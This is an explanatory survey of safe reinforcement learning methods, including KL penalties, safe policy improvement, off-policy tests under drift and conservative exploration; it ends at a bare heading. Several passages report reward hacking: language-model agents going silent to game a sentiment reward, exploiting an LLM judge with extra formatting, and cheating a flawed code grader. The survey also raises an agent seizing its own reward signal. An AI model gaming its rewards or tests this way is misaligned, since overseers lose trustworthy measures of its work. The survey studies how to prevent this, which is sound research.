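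The result is a safety problem only if the agent can find a strategy that earns near-maximal reward and that strategy is bad, such as seizing control of its own reward signal. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed exactly. Even so, the theory gives a reason to prefer KL to total variation, because under a limit on total variation only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the trusted policy is perfect.

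### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen's team tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. The learning agent played a teacher, with the same model as its trusted policy. The agent's reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments.

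A constant penalty per token didn't work. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started learning. The researchers therefore built a policy network whose total divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit. They set the limit at 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three, and discarded one 10-nat agent because it had learned too little.

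The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget in the first few messages establishing this pattern. After that, the model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agent had enough budget for only part of the switch.

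A total of 10 nats over 256 tokens is a looser limit than its average of 0.04 nats per token suggests. It corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

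This is good evidence that an optimiser can adopt a simple behaviour for only a small penalty, and that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. It is weaker evidence for the full theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward and both the imitator and the optimiser are far from ideal. A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post about the penalty's role in safety, suspects that the penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. On this view, a penalised model can still write natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

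### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator itself pessimistic. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose three models assign the fast route probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, and the slow route 100%, 99% and 97%. The imitator gives the fast route 0% and the slow route 97%, and asks a person for help in the remaining 3% of cases.

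If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the people, and an action they would never take still has zero probability. To make the set contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, the designers must set the minimum weight for admitting a model below δ times the true model's starting weight. With δ = 0.05 and a starting weight of one in a million, that minimum must be below 0.00000005, so the set may include many implausible models and the imitator may often ask for help.

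The probability of asking falls to zero over time because the sum of its cubes is finite, but the agent can still make many requests. If the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 200 times in 10,000 steps.

Nobody has tested the proposal, because the imitator requires too much computation and Cohen and colleagues know of no reliable approximation. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible start, but hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what an agent can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another commenter argues that people can judge results such as a cured disease even when the steps are unfamiliar,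 so reward may extend further than imitation.

### Evidence that the penalty works

In experiments with smaller models, the penalty often prevents a collapse. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or another language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

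| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags. When a rule, which is harder to exploit, scored the outputs instead, the KL penalty didn't help. Gradient regularisation did best throughout. It penalises the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks where the reward is likely to be wrong, without holding the policy near its starting point.

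In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty. Ackermann's team notes that developers have since dropped it in some cases where a rule can check the answer, including for GLM-4.5 and a recent Olmo model.

The penalty can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which a program could pass by defining its own test function. Depending on the instructions at test time, the model trained without a penalty cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, even when told not to. A KL penalty cut the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The team then trained the model under one set of instructions and applied the penalty only to replies it wrote without instructions. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy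 was about as high as without a penalty. However, the accuracy gains over the untrained model were only a few points, and runs of the same method differed by nearly as much.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises only changes in the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens. This kept cheating below 3% on tasks where it reached up to 100% under ordinary training. The penalty doesn't constrain the replies, so the bounds above can't explain its success.

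These results are compatible with the theory. Zhao's model never cheated in the tests before training, and the team suggests that their penalty works by making cheating too rare for the learner to find by chance and reinforce. A stronger agent that could work out in advance how much reward cheating would bring wouldn't need to find it by chance.

### Pessimism in the reward model

Another approach is to correct the reward model's overestimates, so that the policy has less to exploit. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) look for a reward model that agrees with people's recorded choices but gives a policy that tries to exploit it the lowest possible score relative to a fixed reference policy. To simulate the exploiting policy, they draw 64 replies from a language model and keep the one with the highest reward. They then train the reward model to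 score such replies lower, using a second training term to stop it from contradicting the recorded choices, and repeat the process.

They tested the result on summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often another language model preferred these summaries to human ones, with the distance from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
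|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

The penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic reward model and lowered the score. But the best result was only 0.6 points above that of a plain reward model with a KL penalty. The gap was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, at 98.3 against 91.8.

Their theorem guarantees performance close to that of any best-of-64 policy that the data cover, assuming that the true reward is among the models considered. Choosing the best of 64 replies can't multiply any reply's probability by more than 64, so it moves the policy at most 4.2 nats from the model it samples. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the policy that ended 114 nats away. The theorem also assumes that the recorded choices reflect what people want now. If preferences drift, requiring the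 reward model to agree with old choices keeps it tied to the old preferences.

### What a fixed anchor does under drift

Suppose the designers keep the robot's policy within 0.5 nats of its trusted policy, which lets it take the fast route on up to 22% of trips. The floor wears until the slip probability is 0.2, and the robot's reward counts only deliveries. Without the limit, the robot would always take the fast route and incur a cost of 1.6. With the limit, the cost is 0.98, just below the cap.

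Suppose instead that people start working in the slow aisles, so that a slow trip costs 2 and a fast one 0.5. The robot should now take the fast route on at least two thirds of trips, which puts its policy at least 2.4 nats from the trusted one. With a limit of 0.5 nats, its average cost is still 1.67, and more data wouldn't reduce it. No single limit works for both changes, since the worn floor requires a limit of at most 0.6 nats and the busy aisles require one of at least 2.4. If the only safe response were an action that the trusted policy never takes, no finite limit would allow it.

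Drift also weakens the penalty when the trusted policy is itself a prediction, because a changed environment produces events that are missing from the records. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty constrains least on such events. A pessimistic imitator would ask for help more often when they occur, so it would need people available just after the change.

Designers can move the anchor occasionally. Ackermann's team reset it to the current policy at regular intervals while training models to summarise text. This beat a fixed anchor for three of four models, and raised the win rate of the smallest model in one family against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. But the best policy after i resets is the same as the best policy under a single penalty i times weaker. Ten resets at a weight of 0.05 amount to a weight of 0.005, which raises the limit on total divergence from 20 nats to 200.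 The resets also follow a schedule, without checking that the new anchor is safe. After a real change in the environment, designers would need evidence from the new environment before trusting a new anchor.

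## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

Designers who want to move an anchor can first test the new policy against the old one. The old policy keeps running while they search its records for a better one, and they switch only when the data give high confidence that the new policy is no worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give two reasons for this caution. Many deployed agents run on large numbers of separate devices that their makers can't update quickly, and in fields such as crop management the results of a change may take years to appear, so a bad update can do damage for a long time.

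### What the test promises

Safe policy improvement means replacing a baseline policy only with one that is, with high probability, no worse. A method takes a set of records, returns a policy π, and must satisfy

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is the true expected return, π_b is the baseline, ζ is the loss the designers will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure they will tolerate. The probability refers to the luck of the records. With ζ = 0.5 parcels and δ = 0.05, at most one set of records in twenty may lead the designers to a policy that delivers over half a parcel less than the baseline.

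The tolerated losses can add up if each new policy becomes the next baseline. After ten replacements, the robot's policy could be 10ζ worse than the one it started with, even if every test's guarantee held.

### Estimating a return without running the policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from records that another policy produced. The standard tool is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one.

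Suppose the warehouse robot chooses a route at the start of each trip and takes the fast one 20% of the time. The designers want to evaluate a policy that takes it 60% of the time. Each fast trip gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each slow trip gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 100 trips include 20 fast ones with 5 parcels each and 80 slow ones with 3 parcels each, the weighted average is (20 × 3 × 5 + 80 × 0.5 × 3)/100 = 4.2 parcels per trip. The new policy would deliver the same average, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2.

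The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. If the robot chooses again at every step, a trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight doubles with each step, because 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2. The variance of the weight is 1 for a one-step trip, 1,023 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. A few trips with very large weights then determine most of the estimate. Laroche's team cites a 2017 result by Guo and colleagues that the amount of data this approach requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

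Because of this noise, designers need a lower confidence bound, a number that the true return exceeds with probability 1 − δ. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute one from data collected under another policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, compared three ways of doing so.

The most cautious way to bound the new policy's expected return from below is to scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, cap each weighted return at c, average them, and subtract margins for their range and variance. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound is valid whatever the distribution of returns. A small c discards much of the contribution from heavily weighted trips, while a large c increases the range margin. With 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.0086c, so at c = 100 it subtracts 0.86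 from the estimate of a return that can't exceed 1.

The t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds than the cautious method, but they rely on assumptions that are usually false. The t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, and the bootstrap estimates the average's distribution by recomputing it on 2,000 random resamples of the data. Thomas and colleagues tried all three methods on simulated data with a long upper tail, which is typical of importance-weighted returns. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the cautious bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

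### Separate data for the search and the test

If designers choose a policy because it looks good on certain records, it will also look good when they test it on those records. If they test two bad policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. Designers who search through thousands of policies are almost certain to find a bad one that looks good.

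Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the trips to find a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. The designers set a performance floor in advance, such as the baseline's measured return, and deploy the candidate only if the lower bound on its performance reaches the floor. Otherwise the algorithm returns no solution, and the old policy stays.

Because the search set is small, the search may find a candidate that fits a few lucky trips and then fails the test. To prevent this, the algorithm can search only among mixtures of a new policy and the initial one. With a mixing share of 50%, if the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm picks the share by cross-validation, which repeatedly searches on part of the search data and scores the result on the rest.

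On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the search needed 900 trips to find an improvement that passed the test with the cautious bound, or 400 when it also used the mixing method. When the researchers repeated the search and test as data came in, the bootstrap version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 trips. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and in none on a small grid or a marketing task based on a large company's data, far below the permitted 5%. On the grid, Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration would have needed more trips than the whole experiment contained to change the policy once.

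The error rate δ applies to each test, so frequent testing weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one bad replacement in k tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 100% after twenty tests and so guarantees nothing. Designers who want a 5% limit over all twenty must run each test at δ = 0.0025, which takes more data.

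### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche's team avoids importance weights. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), first builds a model of the environment by setting each transition probability to its frequency in the records. It then looks for the best policy in this model, but if an action has fewer than N records in a given state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the baseline. The designers choose N. Unlike the ratio limits of Delgrange and colleagues, this rule allows large changes among well-recorded actions.

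Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The records contain them 100, 50 and 5 times, partly because most of the records come from an older policy that rarely chose C. The model estimates their values as 2, 3 and 10. Ordinary learning would always choose C, based on five observations. With a threshold of 20 observations, SPIBB keeps C at its baseline probability of 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to B, which has a higher estimated value than A.

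The performance difference lemma explains why copying works. If the probability of C doesn't change, C's value cancels out of the new policy's gain over the baseline, so an error in that value doesn't affect the estimated gain.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain).

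V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's return minus the baseline's, both measured in the model built from the records. The other term accounts for errors in that model. Raising the threshold shrinks this term, but it also shrinks the estimated gain because the policy can change fewer actions. If the estimated gain is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

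At realistic sample sizes, the theorem guarantees nothing. One of the test problems is a five-by-five grid with four actions and a discount of 0.95. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 128, while returns lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action the policy changes.

The evidence that SPIBB is safe therefore comes from experiments. On the grid, the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche's team generated 100,000 random datasets, used every method to train a policy on each dataset, and compared the methods by their average return and their average over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but regularly produced very poor policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst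 1% of runs, except with a low threshold and only ten trips of data.

Pessimistic methods did badly on this test. A policy chosen for its worst case over an uncertainty set stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, ignored the goal, and did worse than ordinary learning. A method that penalises rarely tried actions was among the best on average, but only at a penalty strength of 0.003. At 0.004 it also stayed in the middle, and at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning. Despite its good average, it also had some catastrophic runs on small datasets. When a working baseline exists, falling back on it seems to be a better response to missing data than assuming the worst.

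This result reversed in randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, where SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets and ordinary learning was both safer and better on average. With a very good baseline, every method except SPIBB and its variant performed unacceptably in the worst 1% of runs.

### Looser rules and unknown baselines

SPIBB's rule forces the policy to keep taking a rare action even when it looks bad. If C's estimated value were 1 instead of 10, the policy would still take it 20% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which lets the policy take a rare action less often than the baseline does but never more often. In this example, the policy would then always take B. The looser rule isn't covered by the improvement theorem, but it was safer than the original in most experiments. An exception was when a random policy had collected the data. The looser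 rule benefits from a sensible baseline's tendency to take good actions, which a random policy lacks.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state, the method multiplies the size of the change in each action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and the total can't exceed a fixed ε. If the uncertainty is one over the square root of the count, it is 0.1 for A and 0.45 for C. With ε = 0.1, the policy can move about 18 points of probability from A to C, which raises C from 20% to 38%. The guarantee is looser than SPIBB's, but in experiments the method found better policies and remained safe.

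Both versions need the baseline's action probabilities, which nobody has when the records come from doctors or call-centre staff. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the frequencies in the records. They prove that the guarantee then has an extra loss of

2R_max/(1 − γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

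where R_max is the largest reward from one step and n is the number of recorded trips, and that the failure probability rises by 2δ′. For the grid, with 10,000 trips and δ′ = 0.01, the extra loss is about 5, which again exceeds the whole range of returns. In experiments, the estimated baseline performed almost as well as the real one.

In the three-action example, the estimated probabilities are 65%, 32% and 3%, close to what the older policy did. The guarantee would then compare the new policy with whatever produced the records, which may not be the policy now running.

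### Fewer records and a safety shield

Different parts of an environment often share the same unknown probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses this to reduce the data that SPIBB needs. If a warehouse has 40 aisles with the same floor and five records of fast driving in each, SPIBB with a threshold of 20 records can't change the policy in any aisle. Pooling the records gives 200 observations of one slip probability, so the policy can change in every aisle. The improvement guarantee stays the same.

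Engelen's team also discards some actions before looking at any data. For each action, they calculate the return if every transition leads to the best possible next state and the return if every transition leads to the worst. If the best case for one action is below the worst case for another, no optimal policy takes the first. Together, these techniques cut the data needed in their experiments by several orders of magnitude. They also quote a tighter version of the SPIBB theorem, but on the grid it only lowers the error term from 128 to about 63.

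SPIBB promises nothing about safety in the ordinary sense. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it takes the baseline's safety for granted. Their method adds a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions. The designers must say which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

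1. Put an interval around each estimated transition probability. Its half-width is √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) ), where n is the number of records of the action and δ_T is the permitted error for one transition.
2. For each action, compute the worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state before a target, over all environments within the intervals, assuming that the policy behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
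3. Forbid every action for which this chance exceeds a limit θ.
4. Share out the baseline's probability of taking forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

The intervals form an uncertainty set, so the shield builds a pessimistic certificate into the improvement step. With 800 possible transitions and a 10% total chance of error, each interval has a half-width of 0.22 after 100 records and 0.07 after 1,000.

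The limit θ applies to each action separately and ignores risks the policy has already taken. Suppose every step on the fast route has a 5% chance of a collision, and the robot could switch to a risk-free route after any step. Each fast step passes a limit of 20%, but a robot that takes ten fast steps in a row has about a 40% chance of colliding. A designer who wants to cap total harm would need a stricter θ or a separate limit on accumulated risk.

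Galesloot's team ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated benchmarks. Shields helped most with small datasets. On the largest benchmark, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen-lake benchmark, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes in the ice but never reached the goal. On random problems with many traps, even the shielded policies had a return slightly below zero when data were scarce, which means they sometimes reached unsafe states.

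### What drift breaks

All these tests assume that the new policy will face the same environment that produced the records. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment differs. Drift in the environment makes the tests unreliable in three places.

The first problem is that the counts can include outdated records. Suppose the records contain 100 fast trips along an aisle, 95 of them from before the floor was replaced. The old floor had a slip probability of 0.05, and the new one has 0.4. The count passes a threshold of 20, so SPIBB treats its estimate for the fast route as reliable. The pooled data suggest a slip probability of about 0.07 and a total cost of 0.54, but the true cost is 3.2, more than three times the safety cap. Pooling across aisles, as Engelen's team does, makes this worse if only one aisle has changed, because records from the other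 39 hide the change.

Average past returns can mislead when a policy's performance is declining. Importance weighting estimates what the new policy would have earned on average during the recorded period. Suppose its estimated returns over four weeks are 10, 9, 8 and 7 parcels, while the baseline delivers a steady 7.5. The new policy averages 8.5, so with enough data a standard test would replace the baseline with it. If the trend continues, the new policy will deliver 6 parcels in the fifth week, fewer than the baseline's 7.5.

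The baseline's performance can also change. Suppose the designers set the performance floor at 5 parcels because the baseline once delivered 5. If business picks up and the baseline now delivers 7, a candidate that delivers 6 passes the test but makes things worse. If business slows and the baseline now delivers 3, the test rejects a candidate that delivers 4, even though it would be an improvement. Drift that lowers both policies' returns by the same amount doesn't affect a direct comparison between them, but it makes a comparison with a fixed number unreliable.

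In one experiment, Laroche's team trained a baseline for a simulated helicopter, then changed the amount of random noise in its flight and collected 10,000 transitions in the changed environment. SPIBB, with a neural network and approximate counts, still improved on the old baseline safely at the higher noise levels. SPIBB can therefore work with a baseline designed for a different environment, provided that the data come from the current one.

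Designers could count only recent records. This makes the counts more accurate but smaller, so more actions revert to the baseline, which may no longer be safe.

### Forecasting the next episode

A test for a changing environment has to compare future returns, so it needs a forecast for both policies. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, took up this problem for digital marketing, where the assumption of a fixed environment is typically false. Chandak and colleagues built a full replacement test in their 2020 work on non-stationary environments, the same work that supplied the drift bound for a fixed policy. That bound was too loose to be useful, so they assume that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time, which is a more direct assumption. Their method is called SPIN, and it repeats these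 steps:

1. Split the recorded episodes into a search set and a test set.
2. For each past episode, estimate what a given policy would have earned in it. SPIN weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which is less noisy than weighting it by the whole episode's product.
3. Fit a curve through these estimates, with the episode number as the only input, and extend it to the future episode of interest.
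4. Compute a confidence interval for the forecast.
5. Use the search set to find the candidate whose forecast has the highest lower bound.
6. On the test set, compute a lower bound for the candidate's forecast and an upper bound for the baseline's. Replace the baseline only if the candidate's lower bound is higher.
7. Collect more data with whichever policy won, and start again.

For an overall error rate of α, each of the two bounds in step 6 may fail with probability α/2. Suppose the candidate's forecast is 8 parcels with a lower bound of 7.2, and the baseline's forecast is 6.5. If the baseline's upper bound is 7.0, SPIN replaces the baseline. If it is 7.4, SPIN keeps the baseline, although the candidate is probably better.

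The curve in step 3 is a weighted sum of fixed shapes, such as sine waves of different wavelengths, with weights fitted by ordinary least squares. If the only shape is a horizontal line, the forecast is the average of past estimates, and SPIN becomes a standard test.

The confidence interval is harder because there is only one history to learn from, and the estimates for some episodes are much noisier than for others. SPIN uses a technique from econometrics called the wild bootstrap, which creates artificial histories by flipping the sign of the gap between each estimate and the fitted curve with probability one half. If the curve is at 6.0 for some episode and the estimate was 6.4, the artificial history has either 6.4 or 5.6 there. Each gap keeps its size, so noisy episodes remain noisy. Ten episodes allow 1,024 possible histories. Refitting the curve to an artificial history gives another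 forecast, and many repetitions show how far a forecast can stray by chance.

Chandak's team proves that, given the assumptions and sine-wave shapes, the interval's coverage approaches the desired level as the number of episodes grows, but they have no guarantee for a finite number of episodes. SPIN also reuses test data in later tests, which makes the tests slightly dependent on each other. Using only new data for each test would avoid this but widen the intervals.

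### How often SPIN fails

The main experiment used the seasonal recommender system described earlier. The starting baseline was close to the best policy for the first episode, as an expert's initial settings might be, and the target error rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the baseline, as a percentage of cases, with the improvement over the baseline in brackets. Each figure is an average over 1,000 settings of the method's parameters, so it reflects what a user could expect without special tuning.

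| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Test that assumes no drift | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

Under drift, SPIN was far safer than the standard test, though it still missed its 5% target at the two higher drift speeds. It also gained more, because the standard test sometimes replaced the baseline with something worse. Without drift, the standard test gained more because it doesn't use data to estimate a trend that isn't there. The last row shows that forecasting alone is not enough, because when forecasts are noisy, the policy with the best forecast is often just lucky.

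The split between search and test data made little difference to safety. With only a quarter of the data in the test set, the failure rate under fast drift fell to 5.4%, but the gain also fell to 0.14 because fewer candidates passed.

A second experiment simulated the treatment of type 1 diabetes. Each episode was a day in a patient's life, the baseline was a doctor's initial insulin prescription, and the patient's sensitivity to insulin changed over time. The performance trends in this simulator can violate SPIN's smoothness assumption, which makes the experiment more realistic. SPIN and the standard test improved the treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate close to the target. Under the standard test, a patient would do better on average but spend some periods on a worse prescription than the doctor's.

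### What SPIN takes for granted

SPIN assumes that performance follows a smooth curve of the chosen kind, so it can't handle abrupt breaks. It also requires a pattern that holds over the whole history, because the number of shapes stays fixed while the number of episodes grows. For example, a purely seasonal curve fitted to a floor that steadily wears down would eventually forecast a recovery. Chandak's team suggests loosening this requirement with autoregressive models, which predict each value from the most recent ones and so can follow local changes.

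The method also assumes that the policy's actions don't cause the drift. Suppose each fast trip raises the slip probability by 0.01, and the baseline takes the fast route on 20% of trips. In the records, the probability rises by an average of 0.002 per trip. Starting from 0.05, a forecast for ten trips ahead gives 0.07 for any policy, so the estimated cost of a candidate that always takes the fast route is 0.56. If the robot takes the fast route on all ten trips, the probability reaches 0.15 and the cost is 1.2, above the cap.

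The 2023 off-policy evaluation work by Chandak and colleagues drops this assumption, but it covers only evaluation. A test for replacing a policy would also need a search and a safety check.

SPIN also requires each past policy to have given every action at least some minimum probability, because importance weighting needs records of every action the candidate might take. Pessimistic policies often fail this condition because they avoid uncertain actions. If the robot has never taken the fast route, a candidate that always takes it gets an estimated return of zero, and the test will never accept it, even if the floor is now dry. If the robot takes the fast route on 1% of trips, each fast trip has a weight of 100 in the candidate's estimate, and collecting just 20 of them takes about 2,000 trips. The robot could collect them sooner by driving fast more often, but it would then be running an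 untested policy, and the designers would need to limit how much performance it may lose.

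## Keeping cumulative performance close to a baseline

Conservative exploration lets a deployed policy try actions that may turn out badly, as long as its total reward never falls below a fixed fraction of what the baseline policy would have received. Unlike a replacement test, which relies on the old policy's records, it collects its own data and limits the reward lost in doing so.

The theory began with bandits, learning problems without states in which the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, in each round. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The current design is the baseline. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

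total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per round and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. Because the rule uses expected rewards, an unlucky day with few clicks doesn't break it.

### Paying for experiments

The budget is the amount by which the total reward exceeds the required total. Suppose the baseline's mean reward is μ₀ = 0.5 and the allowed fractional loss is α = 0.1. Each round then requires 0.45, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might give no reward, which would use up 0.45, so the learner needs nine baseline rounds before trying it. Its total after ten rounds would then be 4.5, which just meets the requirement. If earlier data show that the arm gives at least 0.4, one baseline round is enough to cover a trial.

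Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each arm's expected reward.
2. Propose the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, as the standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method does.
3. Calculate the budget that would remain after playing it, valuing every play of a non-baseline arm at the lower end of its interval.
4. Play the proposed arm if the result is at least zero, and otherwise play the baseline.

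With probability 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct at all times and the constraint holds in every round.

A simpler plan is to play the baseline until the budget covers everything an ordinary learner could lose, and then explore freely. In the worst case, this multiplies the regret, the total shortfall compared with the best arm, by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Under Conservative UCB, the constraint adds only about KL/(αμ₀) to the regret, where K is the number of alternative arms and L grows logarithmically. Wu and colleagues prove that any method must incur about this much regret, apart from the logarithm, even if the constraint applies only in the last round. In their simulation with α = 0.1, a baseline yielding 0.5, one arm yielding 0.6 and three yielding 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB.

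Conservative UCB still plays the baseline more often than it needs to. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that knew its exact budget, and its regret was almost the same as without a constraint. Most of the added regret therefore comes from underestimating the budget. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each arm, although errors in different arms partly cancel. For 16 arms played 100 times each, the separate margins add up to about four times the margin needed for the total of all 1,600 rewards. Garcelon and colleagues' method uses one margin for the total. If the proposed arm is too risky, it also looks for another arm that the budget covers before going back to the baseline.

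### When actions change the state

A robot's action determines where it is afterwards, unlike a visitor's click, which doesn't affect the next visitor. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step, and the warehouse robot spends one step trying a side aisle that turns out to be a dead end. It earns nothing there or during the 20 steps it needs to get back. The trial uses 21 × 0.45 = 9.45 of the budget, which takes 189 baseline steps to build up. Following the baseline may not rebuild the budget at first, because the baseline earns less from the dead end than it would have if the robot had followed it all along.

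This makes it harder to say what to compare the learner with. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) consider four versions of the constraint and reject three.

One way to measure cumulative performance is to add up, at each step, the long-run average reward of the policy the learner is running. This ignores the time a policy takes to start earning its usual reward. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 50 steps and 0.6 per step after that has a long-run average of 0.6. A learner that drops it after 50 steps would have a measured total of 30, though it earned nothing.

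The constraint can compare the rewards that the learner and the baseline actually receive. When rewards are noisy, no learner can guarantee that it will meet this constraint, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time, so the constraint would keep getting looser. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains received rewards, with health care and investment in mind. The learner can be certain of meeting such a constraint only if the baseline's payoff is steady, since a noisy baseline could violate it in the first round.

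Averaging over all possible outcomes, including all the policies the learner might have chosen, removes the effect of luck. But the learner sees only one run, so to estimate this average it would have to simulate its own learning many times in an estimated model, and the error of that simulation grows with time.

One way to compare cumulative performance with a baseline is to treat the policies run so far as a fixed schedule and compare its expected reward with the baseline's, starting from the same state. This excludes luck but accounts for the time each policy takes to reach its usual performance, and the learner can bound the difference from its data.

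### CUCRL2

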